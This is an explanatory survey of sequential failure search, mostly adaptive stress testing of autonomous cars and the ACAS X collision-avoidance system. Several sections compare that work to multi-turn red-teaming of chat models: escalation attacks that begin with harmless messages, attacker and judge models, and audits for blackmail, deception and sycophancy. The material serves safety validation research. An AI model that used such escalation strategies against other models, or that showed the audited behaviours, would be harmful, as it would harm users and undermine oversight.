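# Failure search as a sequential decision problem, in driving simulation and in multi-turn attacks on language models

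## What it means to search for a failure step by step

Engineers who test the safety of a car, an aircraft system or a piece of software often cannot prove that it will never fail, so they look for failures instead. They run the system in simulation, disturb its surroundings and see whether it fails. Language models are tested in much the same way, through *red teaming*. A person or another language model sends messages to a chat model and tries to get a reply that the chat model should not give. In both fields, many important failures take several steps to produce, so the tester must repeatedly choose what to try next based on what has happened so far.

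*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual engineering set-up, in which the system is a black box. Testers can feed it inputs and watch what it does, but its insides are unknown to them or too complex to reason about. A large neural network is a black box in this sense even to people who have its weights.

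### A crosswalk and a conversation

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car driving towards a pedestrian crosswalk on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. The car is the *system under test*. Its driving program holds 25 miles an hour when the road is clear and slows for the nearest pedestrian in the road, but ignores anyone still on the kerb. The *tester* is a learning program that picks six numbers for each pedestrian at each time step: two components of acceleration, and four errors in what the car's sensors report about the pedestrian's position and velocity. Each such choice is a *disturbance*, and the *failure event* is a collision. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres a second, with the pedestrian 2 metres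 away and walking at 1 metre a second. Without braking, the car would reach the crosswalk in a little over three seconds.

Because some disturbances are far more plausible than others, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues supply a *nominal model*, a probability model of how pedestrians and sensors ordinarily behave. Each of the six numbers follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the average pedestrian keeps a steady course and the average sensor reading is correct. A *trajectory* is a whole run, including all its states and choices. The *trajectory likelihood* is the probability (for continuous quantities, the probability density) of the tester's series of choices under the nominal model. A trajectory in which a pedestrian lunges at the car has a low likelihood. The model is crude, and Koren and colleagues point out that a real pedestrian's movements might depend on where the car is and whether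 the pedestrian is paying attention.

In the second case, the system under test, called the *target*, is a chat model. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) audits Google's Gemma 3 chat models in conversations of up to twelve turns. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is the tester, or *attacker*, and writes the user's messages. In a separate role as *judge*, the same model scores each of the target's replies from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as blackmail, disregard for animal welfare or flattering agreement with a user's delusion. The failure event is a reply that shows the behaviour.

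A multi-turn attack on a language model differs from the crosswalk example in two ways. The target samples its replies at random, so it may refuse a message on one attempt and comply with the same message on another. The attack also has no nominal model of what real users write, so the attacker may send whatever works.

### The Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice, gives both cases the same form. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

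At the crosswalk, the state consists of the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car. The action is the disturbance, which sets the pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor errors. In each transition, the simulator moves the pedestrians, passes the noisy measurements to the car and lets the car respond. Because the tester chooses the accelerations and sensor errors, each action leads to exactly one next state.

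In a conversation the state is the transcript so far, the action is the next user message, and the transition is the target's reply. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) write out the probability of this transition in *There are Levels to It*. A language model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on everything before it, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

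The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A conversation satisfies it almost by definition, because the transcript contains the past. A simulator may not satisfy it. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system that they received as compiled software, with its internal state hidden. They used the list of choices made so far as the state, since replaying that list from the start brings the simulator back to the same point. So the history can serve as the state in both fields.

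Three more terms complete the apparatus. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return that a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and it obeys a recursion:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

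The value of a state is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. If the tester takes the best action at every step instead of the one its policy prescribes, the same recursion gives the optimal value $V^{*}(s)$.

Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, because their simulations always end after a limited number of steps. Jao and Lampinen set it to 0.9. With that setting, if the judge scores three successive replies 0, 0 and 1, the third has value 1, the second 0.9 and the first 0.81. The first two replies are harmless, and their values are high only because of the third.

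### A three-step example

In a toy problem that illustrates these parts, a run lasts three steps. At each step, independently of the others, the environment acts ordinarily (o) with probability 0.9 or unusually (u) with probability 0.1. In the driving version, u might be a pedestrian's sudden change of pace, and in the chat version, a message that ordinary users seldom write. Only three of the eight possible sequences can fail: oou, ouu and uuu. They always fail in the driving version. In the chat version, the target samples its final reply, so they fail with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, respectively.

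| Sequence | Probability under the nominal model | Chance of failure, driving | Chance of failure, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| oou | 0.081 | 1 | 0.2 |
| ouu | 0.009 | 1 | 0.9 |
| uuu | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the other five together | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |

Let the reward be 1 for a failure at the end and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 1$. The value of a state is then the chance of failing from there. If the environment follows the nominal model, the value at the start of the driving version is 0.081 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.091, or about one run in eleven.

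In the chat version, the recursion starts from the values after two messages, which are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if both were ordinary and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if only the second was unusual. Weighting these by the probability of each second message gives the value after one ordinary message, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.027. After an unusual opening the value is only 0.005, because only the continuation uu can still end in failure. The value at the start is therefore 0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0248, which means about one conversation in forty fails.

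Suppose an attacker chooses the messages and opens with an ordinary one. The highest failure chance it can then reach is 0.9 if its second message is unusual and 0.2 if it is ordinary. Neither second message produces a failure or earns any reward, so an attacker that looked only at the harm done so far would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Early steps can also make failure impossible. If the attacker sends an unusual message and then an ordinary one, nothing it does afterward can cause a failure.

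### Early steps that do no harm

The crosswalk has the same structure. While the pedestrian is on the kerb, the car does not react to a slight change in their pace, but that change determines where they will be when the car arrives. By the time the pedestrian is in the road and the driving program reacts, there may be too little distance left to stop. Sensor errors can build up in a similar way, because the car smooths its measurements over time and part of each error carries into the next estimate. A post by the Stanford AI Lab on black-box safety validation describes an adaptive cruise control system whose failures involved complicated movements by the vehicle in front that ordinary sampling would rarely find.

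The evidence from language models points the same way, though it comes from many different kinds of failure. Jao and Lampinen note that sycophancy, strategic deception and blackmail tend to appear only in particular contexts, often several turns into an interaction. *Escalation attacks* rely on this, starting with harmless requests and moving step by step towards a harmful one. Two passages may also each be harmless but toxic when read together. For this reason, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which works with language models that continue a text instead of holding a chat, scores the target's passage both alone and together with the tester's passage before it.

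Many automated attacks take several rounds without being sequential in this sense. Belaire and colleagues point to methods that improve a prompt over many rounds, where each round is a fresh attempt and the target sees nothing of the earlier ones. Such a method can learn from failed attempts, but it cannot build on a reply within the same conversation. Belaire and colleagues add that leaving out the history may inflate the measured success rate, because the target loses context that it could have used to recognise the attack. Since history can help both the attacker and the target, which effect is larger has to be measured for each target.

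### Random runs, fixed plans and sequential search

The simplest way to look for failures is *random simulation*, in which a tester draws every disturbance from the nominal model, runs the system and counts the failures. This needs no learning and produces failures at their rate under that model, but nothing steers the runs towards failure. Even in the small three-step example, with two options per step, a tester needs about 3,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing uuu at least once. Failures are far rarer in a mature safety-critical system, and as Lee and colleagues observe, a random run has to hit on the right values in the right order.

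A tester can instead choose the whole series of disturbances before the run begins, as one fixed list of numbers. An optimiser proposes a list, the simulator returns a single score, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, and the optimiser adjusts the list. The simulator does not have to reveal its state, and the tester can draw on decades of work on general-purpose optimisers. But the list can be long. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues found that one of their search methods needed 100 time steps to cover the crosswalk scenario. At six numbers per step, that makes a list of 600 numbers for a single pedestrian. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the approach has drawbacks because the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run, and because the optimiser usually makes no use of the environment's state during the run.

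*Sequential search* builds the trajectory one step at a time and looks at the state before each choice. Many trajectories share the same beginning, so a tester that rejects a bad start also rules out every trajectory that continues from it. In the example, a tester that has learned that u followed by o never leads to a failure can rule out two of the eight sequences. The reduction is much larger in longer runs. Jao and Lampinen keep four conversations open and try two new messages in each, which requires 96 replies from the target over twelve turns. A full tree with two messages after every reply would have 4,096 endings. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) applies the idea to an obstacle-avoiding car, using partial simulations to extend or change a trajectory so that it doesn't have to run each test from the beginning.

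Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from repeated trial runs, can need many samples and a training procedure that is complex and sometimes brittle. Methods that plan a path through the states usually have to return the simulator to an earlier point, which some simulators do not allow. Returning to an earlier point is easier in a conversation, because the tester can keep the transcript up to that point and send a different next message.

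A policy, unlike a fixed list, can also react to events the tester doesn't control, which matters more for chat than for driving. At the crosswalk the tester controls every source of chance, so a fixed list can reproduce any trajectory a policy could find, and the policy's advantage is finding it sooner. In a conversation the attacker doesn't control the target's replies. A policy can choose its next message based on the last reply, whereas a script written in advance continues unchanged even after a refusal. The three-step example is too simple to show this, because chance enters only with the last reply, so the attacker has no later turn in which to react.

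### What the search should find

A tester may be satisfied with finding any failure at all, which engineers call *falsification*. Testers who want more hold three main views on what the goal should be.

The search can have three different goals. The first is to find the most likely failure, meaning the failing trajectory to which the nominal model gives the highest probability. This is the aim of *adaptive stress testing*, the method that Lee and colleagues set out. The second is to find the most effective attack, meaning the policy expected to draw the most harm from the target. Belaire and colleagues frame their search this way. The third is to sample failures in proportion to their probability, so that the samples represent the whole distribution of failures. *Model-Based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent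 Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) both aim to estimate this distribution.

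## The case for finding the most likely failure

A tester that controls enough of the surroundings can make almost any system fail. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No driving program could avoid that crash, and a tester that steers the other car can arrange it in nearly every scenario, so engineers learn little from finding it. Lee and colleagues conclude that in a random environment, testers should look for the most likely failure. Most falsification methods instead look for the lowest *robustness*, roughly the worst violation of the safety requirement.

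The argument comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method on software that warns pilots of a coming collision. Its premise is that nobody can eliminate the risk of collision, because surveillance data are noisy, pilots take seconds to respond, and they tolerate only so many alerts. Since some collisions will remain possible, designers need to know how they come about.

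Koren and colleagues add two reasons for finding the most likely failure. Its likelihood is an upper limit on that of any other single failure, and it shows engineers a way of failing that they can repair. They also admit that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the search may settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

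### From a constraint to a reward

Let $x_t$ be the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ the probability (or density) that the nominal model gives to that disturbance in that state. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known, so the trajectory likelihood is a product. If $E$ is the set of failure states and the run ends at step $T$, the search is for

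$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

In the driving version of the three-step example the answer is oou, with probability 0.081.

A reinforcement learning program needs a reward in place of the constraint, and it maximises a sum of rewards, not a product. Lee and colleagues therefore use

$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without one} \\ \ln p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

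Here $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, and $d$ is the *miss distance*, a user-chosen measure of how close the run came to failing.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because $\ln(ab) = \ln a + \ln b$. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the trajectory with the largest sum of logs also has the largest product. Every failing trajectory receives the same $R_E$, so their total rewards differ only in log-likelihood, which is −2.51 for oou, −4.71 for ouu and −6.91 for uuu. The sum equals the log of the trajectory's likelihood only without discounting, because a discount would shrink the penalty for an unlikely disturbance the later it came.

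Trajectories that do not fail compete for the same reward, however, and they are usually more likely. In the example, the uneventful run ooo has probability 0.729. Its return is $\ln 0.729 - d$, while the return of oou is $\ln 0.081 + R_E$. The failure scores higher only if

$$R_E + d > \ln\frac{0.729}{0.081} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

If $R_E + d$ is only 1, the tester earns the most reward by letting nothing happen. The reward singles out the most likely failure only if the same kind of inequality holds against every trajectory that does not fail, each with its own likelihood and miss distance. The inequality is harder to satisfy for near misses, because their $d$ is small and $R_E$ must make up nearly all of the difference. The condition is easier to meet because logarithms grow slowly. If the most likely failure had a probability of one in a million, the threshold against the same uneventful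 run would rise only to 13.5.

Lee and colleagues state this condition in words, as a requirement that $R_E$ and $-d$ differ by enough, but their derivation is less rigorous than their conclusion. In its last line, they replace the sum of logs with the product of probabilities, leave $R_E$ and $d$ unchanged, and cite the convexity of the logarithm as the reason. The relevant property is that the logarithm is increasing, which justifies the swap only among failing trajectories. Because the constants stay the same, the swap changes the overall problem. With products, the threshold in the example would be 0.729 − 0.081 = 0.648, so at $R_E + d = 1$ the two versions of the reward would pick different trajectories.

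The miss distance was added to fix a problem with an earlier design. The first reward in the 2015 paper gave 0 for a failure and minus infinity for a run without one. This made the constraint absolute and required no threshold, but it also made all harmless runs equally bad. A run in which two aircraft passed 600 feet apart scored the same as one in which they never met, so the reward could not guide the search toward a failure, and Lee and colleagues observed that the search amounted largely to random simulation. Penalising a run by its miss distance gives a higher reward to runs that come closer to a failure. Once the search reaches a failure, severity makes no difference, since a glancing contact earns the same $R_E$ as a head-on crash, and all further effort goes into finding a more likely failure.

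### Tree search over random seeds

The tester can't observe the aircraft software's state, and large simulators often have many components that each keep their own state. Lee and colleagues therefore have the tester choose *random seeds* instead of disturbances. A seed is a set of integers that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws. At each step the tester gives the simulator a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the nominal model. The simulator returns the probability density of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, but not the disturbance itself or the state.

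Seeds picked at random produce disturbances as often as they ordinarily occur, so a tester that only picks at random is doing random simulation. The tester improves on this by reusing seeds that led toward a failure. Seeds with neighbouring numbers produce unrelated disturbances, so the tester cannot make a turn slightly tighter by changing a seed slightly and has to draw a new seed instead.

To decide which seeds to reuse, Lee and colleagues adapt *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known for its success in computer Go. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, which the tester replays to return there. One iteration runs a whole encounter from start to finish. The tester begins at the root and, at each node it has visited before, either tries a new seed or follows an old one. Among the old seeds it follows the one with the highest value of

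$$Q(\bar{s}, \bar{x}) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\bar{s})}{N(\bar{s}, \bar{x})}}$$

where $Q$ is the average return so far from using seed $\bar{x}$ after the list $\bar{s}$, $N(\bar{s})$ counts the visits to the node, and $N(\bar{s}, \bar{x})$ counts how often the tester has chosen that seed there. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried. When the tester arrives at a list that is not yet in the tree, it adds the list as a new node and finishes the encounter with random seeds, a stage called the *rollout*. It then works back up the tree and updates each $Q$ with the rewards that followed.

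*Progressive widening* limits when the search can try a new seed instead of reusing an old one. There are so many possible seeds that a tester who could always pick a new one would never try any seed twice, and every estimate would rest on a single run. The rule therefore allows a new seed only while the node has fewer than $kN(\bar{s})^{\alpha}$ seeds. With the aircraft study's settings, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a root node visited 2,000 times has about 320 different first seeds, with an average of about six visits per seed.

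$Q$ averages over mostly random rollouts, so it measures how promising a beginning is and may be a poor guide to the best ending. Lee and colleagues therefore separately record the trajectory with the highest return, because it probably occurred during a rollout and the tree does not store rollouts. The seeds determine everything that happens, so engineers can reproduce the failure by replaying the recorded list of seeds.

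With unlimited iterations, this kind of search converges on the best trajectory. After a few thousand, it returns the most likely failure it has found, but a more likely one may exist. This weakens the first of Koren and colleagues' two reasons. The probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure, but a search that may have missed that failure only shows that the limit is at least as high as the probability of the one it found.

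Later work has kept the objective but changed the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to software that predicts an aircraft's route. Its search inserts the best choice found so far into the middle of each rollout, which concentrates effort on finding more likely versions of known failures. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test collision-avoidance software for ships. They handle hidden state without replaying seeds by training a neural network with a memory of past observations to steer the other ships. The trained network works on new encounters and on another version of the software, whereas the tree search has to start again for every encounter.

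### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

The aircraft software was a prototype of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large transport aircraft carry. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The failure event is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

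The tester controls how the pilots turn, climb and change speed when they are not following an advisory. The nominal model of this behavior is a statistical model of air traffic from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, learned from radar data covering the whole US airspace. The simulated pilots obey every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and usually three seconds after any later one. The tester can still make an aircraft turn during an advisory, because the advisory governs only its vertical movement.

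Lee and colleagues ran a separate search from each of 100 starting positions for pairs of aircraft, with 2,000 iterations of up to 50 one-second steps. Eighteen of the searches found a near mid-air collision. The other 82 may have missed one, or none may have been reachable. Plain random simulation of these two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. When three aircraft flew towards a common point, 25 of 100 searches found a near mid-air collision, with 1,000 iterations each.

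These percentages are not failure rates, because the starting positions come from a distribution that favours encounters likely to end badly, and the tester then acts to make them end badly. Other analysts ran a later prototype through nearly six million simulated encounters without an adversary and estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in 5,700.

One of the 18 trajectories has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. In this encounter, the two aircraft cross in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots have begun to respond. One then starts its climb from below the other, and the system reverses its advice too late. The density is a product of densities for continuous quantities, so its size depends on the units, and it should not be read as the chance of such an encounter. Measuring vertical speed in feet per minute instead of feet per second would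 divide it by 60 for every vertical speed drawn, without making the encounter any rarer. The density also leaves out how likely the aircraft's starting positions were.

Lee and colleagues call the figure an unnormalised measure of likelihood, suited to relative comparison. Comparisons are safest between trajectories with the same start, number of aircraft and number of steps, because a change of units then affects both figures equally. One of the three-aircraft collisions has a density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, about a hundred billion times the altitude crossing's. Lee and colleagues describe that collision as very rare, and the ratio does not mean that it happens a hundred billion times as often.

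The figure does help with the reward threshold. Its natural logarithm is about −40. Aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a harmless run loses at least 100 points if distances are in feet. Even with $R_E = 0$, a harmless run could outscore this failure only if its log density were above 60.

Lee and colleagues sorted the collisions by hand and found that few had a single cause. Several involved badly timed altitude crossings, one with an aircraft turning at about 1.5 times the standard rate. In others, a pilot flew hard against an advisory before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. These sudden manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than the nominal model implies, because ACAS X also warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator leaves those warnings out.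 A failure can therefore rank as the most likely under a model because of something the model omits. Designers could guard against such manoeuvres by making ACAS X issue advisories earlier, but pilots would then get more alerts in encounters where nothing was wrong.

The three-aircraft collision with the high density exposed a design defect. ACAS X uses messages between pairs of aircraft to decide which climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two, and then all three follow the same vertical instruction and keep closing horizontally. The developers already knew of the problem when Lee and colleagues reported it to them. The search found a real flaw without using any knowledge of the program's internals, which is good evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that it finds flaws experts would miss. Lee and colleagues say their results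 contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

### Failures that a baseline avoids

An authority deciding whether to replace TCAS also needs to know whether the new system fails anywhere that the old one succeeds. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extends the method to this comparison. Two copies of the simulator, one with the system under test and one with the baseline, receive the same seed at every step. The seed produces the same disturbances in both copies until the two systems give different advice. The simulator states then differ too, and the same seed may produce different pilot behaviour in each copy.

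The reward adds $R_E$ if the system under test fails and subtracts its miss distance if it does not. It subtracts $R_E$ if the baseline fails and adds the baseline's miss distance if it does not. At all other steps, the tester receives the log likelihoods from both copies. Together, the two copies behave like one simulator driven by seeds, so the same tree search works on them.

The threshold for $R_E$ is harder to meet here, because a wide miss by the baseline now adds to the score. Suppose that in one run neither system fails, and the aircraft pass 600 feet apart under the new system and 2,000 feet apart under the old. Before likelihood is counted, that run scores 1,400, while a run in which the new system fails and the old one keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart scores $R_E + 600$. If $R_E$ is below 800, the first run scores higher even though it contains no failure.

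Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for near collisions that ACAS X allowed and TCAS avoided. Each search took three hours on one processor and returned its ten best trajectories. Of the 27,000 trajectories, 28 contained a near collision, and these came from 10 of the starting positions. The later article also reports the same experiment with the roles reversed, which found 39 near collisions that TCAS allowed and ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions. Comparing the number of starting positions is better because trajectories from one search can be close variants of each other. ACAS X does better on both counts, in line with earlier random simulations.

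The individual cases also point to causes. In one, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet a second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they cross in altitude before the pilots can respond. It then strengthens its advisories in the original directions, which now bring the aircraft together. In the same encounter, TCAS issues no advisory and the aircraft miss each other. Lee and colleagues connect this failure to a deliberate design choice in ACAS X, which alerts late to avoid unnecessary alerts, at the expense of safety when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In a case where TCAS does worse, it issues its first advisories just as two aircraft cross in altitude and then reverses them. Because the pilots take time to respond, each response comes too late, and the third crossing ends in a near collision. ACAS X alerts slightly earlier in that encounter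 and does not reverse its advisories, perhaps because it tracks vertical speed better.

### Failures other than the likeliest

Finding the most likely failure gives little information about the others. Suppose a system has one failing trajectory with probability 0.01 and a thousand others with probability 0.0001 each. The search should return the first, yet the others account for ten elevenths of the total failure probability. Koren and colleagues' upper limit applies to each of them separately but gives no useful limit on their total. The problem is worse with continuous disturbances, because a narrow peak of high density can contain less probability than a broad region of lower density. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* objects that falsification methods in general, including adaptive stress testing, tend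 to converge on a single failure and leave the space of possible failures unexplored. In their survey, Corso and colleagues treat estimating the total probability of failure as a separate task, and the one that matters for acceptance and certification.

The aircraft studies partly avoid the problem by starting a new search from each encounter, so their 18 near collisions include several types. The differential study goes further by returning ten trajectories per search instead of one. It also penalises runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those failures and wanted to see others. Such a penalty can work for known failures, but someone has to recognise and describe each type before the search can avoid it.

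A criticism from within the same research group is more damaging. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that in driving tests the method keeps finding similar failures, and that many of them are unavoidable, such as a pedestrian walking into a car that has already stopped. Rewarding likelihood was supposed to exclude unavoidable crashes. It does exclude the oncoming car that swerves without warning, but a pedestrian can walk into a stationary car without doing anything very unusual, so that collision can score well.

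Corso, Du and colleagues try two changes to the reward. One counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke a set of safe-driving rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The other gives a larger reward to failures whose trajectories are far from those of failures already found, measured by the average distance between corresponding segments. The second change makes the search balance likelihood against novelty, using a weight the user sets, instead of seeking only the most likely failure.

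*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) first estimates how failures are distributed over all possible inputs, then picks the most likely failure from that estimate. The estimate also covers the other failures.

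## Most-likely-failure search applied to driving

The aircraft studies could take their nominal model from radar records of the whole US airspace. Koren and colleagues wrote their own simple pedestrian model for the crosswalk experiment. That experiment became the usual test case for the method in driving, and several later changes to the method fix weaknesses it exposed.

### The crosswalk experiments

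To score a disturbance $a$, Koren and colleagues measure its *Mahalanobis distance* from the expected disturbance, which is zero for all six of the tester's numbers. With independent components, this is the ordinary distance after dividing each component by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$M(a) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \\ -\ln(1 + M(a)) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

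where $D$ is the distance between the car and the closest pedestrian. The collisions in the experiment lose at most about 160 points, so each of them easily outscores a run without a collision.

The step reward only roughly approximates likelihood. The log density of a bell curve falls with $M^2/2$, so one large deviation should be penalized more than several small ones. A run with one disturbance at distance 4 has a log density 8 below that of an undisturbed run. A run with four disturbances at distance 1 is only 2 below, which makes it about 400 times as likely as the first. But the rewards are −1.61 for the first run and −2.77 for the second, so the tester earns more reward for the less likely run.

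Koren and colleagues compare the seed-based tree search from the aircraft studies with *deep reinforcement learning*. The latter uses a neural network that takes the relative positions and velocities as input and outputs the centre of a bell curve, from which the tester draws its disturbance. After each batch of 4,000 simulated steps, training raises the probability of choices that did better than expected and limits how much the policy can change at once.

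All the pedestrians start at 1.4 metres a second. The distances in the table run from the middle of the car's lane.

| Starting position | Simulator calls, tree search | Simulator calls, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search, sensor noise set to zero | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
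| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues say that deep learning needs less than 1 per cent of the calls that tree search needs. That holds in the first and third scenarios, but in the second the figure is 43 per cent. These percentages count the tree search's average 100 times over, to represent the calls needed for confidence in its results. A single tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 calls to reach a collision, far fewer than deep learning used. In the other two scenarios a single search took about 5 million and 16 million calls, which is still 6 to 16 times as many as deep learning used.

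Deep learning also found the better-scoring collision every time. Much of the gap comes from sensor noise. Each seed sets the acceleration and the noise together, so the tree search cannot keep a useful acceleration while setting the noise to zero. The reward penalizes small noise out of proportion to how unlikely it is. Noise at distance 0.1 in each of 100 steps lowers the score by 9.5 points but the log density by only 0.5. The tree search still scores worse in all three scenarios when the noise is set to zero, so noise explains only part of the gap.

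The second scenario is the most useful to an engineer. A pedestrian who keeps walking from 4 metres away collides with the car, and the tester hardly has to interfere. The car is at fault because it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending its sensing range beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turns towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those collisions and concede that the designer can learn nothing to fix from them.

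### Pedestrians who walk into cars

An engineer could fairly object that such a tester finds failures by making pedestrians behave implausibly. The likelihood term penalises only behaviour that is unlikely under the nominal pedestrian model, which doesn't depend on the car's position. A swerve towards the car is therefore as likely as a swerve away from it, although real pedestrians try to avoid being hit. A better pedestrian model would answer part of the objection, but work so far has mostly changed the reward instead.

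Corso and colleagues base their first reward change on the safe-driving rules of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, which would prevent all collisions if everyone obeyed them. The rules set a minimum safe distance, calculated from speeds, braking power and response time, and prescribe a proper response once a situation becomes dangerous, such as braking at a certain rate. A collision counts only if improper responses take up a large enough fraction of the run. In runs that do not count, a term based on that fraction replaces the distance $D$. The printed formula subtracts the fraction, which would discourage the behaviour that the tester is supposed to look for, so the sign is probably a misprint.

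To compare the rewards, Corso and colleagues trained a policy with each and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each policy. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. In one example, a pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it drives past. Under the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, which lasted more than a quarter of the run in most cases. In one example, sensor noise keeps the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it.

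The verdict depends heavily on the settings. Corso and colleagues assume braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity and no response delay, because their simulated car has none. For a car at 25 miles an hour and a pedestrian crossing at right angles, the safe distance is then about 9 metres. A response time of one second would add at least 11 metres, so many more moments would count as dangerous. Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these values carefully.

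Corso and colleagues tested their other change, the bonus for failures unlike those already found, in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. With the original reward, all 25 failures found had a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, 15 were still of this kind, but in four the first car braked too little, and in six the second car followed it too closely. The bonus made the failures more varied, but it does not by itself exclude those in which the car is blameless. The researchers left combining the two changes to future work.

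*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) drops the likelihood term. Its tester drives a second car on a simulated two-lane highway and can change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. It earns a bonus of 30 for a *valid* collision. A collision is invalid if the tester's car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. The tester is penalized for invalid collisions, and the penalty grows the further the gap fell short of the safe distance. The rules draw on ISO 34502, an international standard for highway test scenarios.

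However, the rules establish only that the tested car could have avoided the crash, not how often other drivers behave that way. Both cars start at 25 metres a second, and at equal speeds the safe-distance formula gives 10 metres, or 0.4 seconds of travel. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the car ahead can avoid a collision from that distance. A human driver who cut in that close would be driving recklessly.

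Humeniuk and colleagues ran each method for 4,000 evaluations. An earlier learning tester that was rewarded equally for all collisions found fewer valid ones than a genetic algorithm, which evolved fixed lists of manoeuvres and could not react to the tested car. A learning tester with the validity reward beat both. Reacting to the car therefore helped little until the reward favoured valid collisions. Humeniuk and colleagues then replayed the successful manoeuvres from new starting positions, which raised the number of valid failures by another 60 to 70 per cent. For each of the two systems tested, they sorted roughly 200 distinct failures into about 12 patterns. Both systems were small neural networks in a two-dimensional simulator, so these counts are weak evidence about commercial driving software.

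### One policy for many starting conditions

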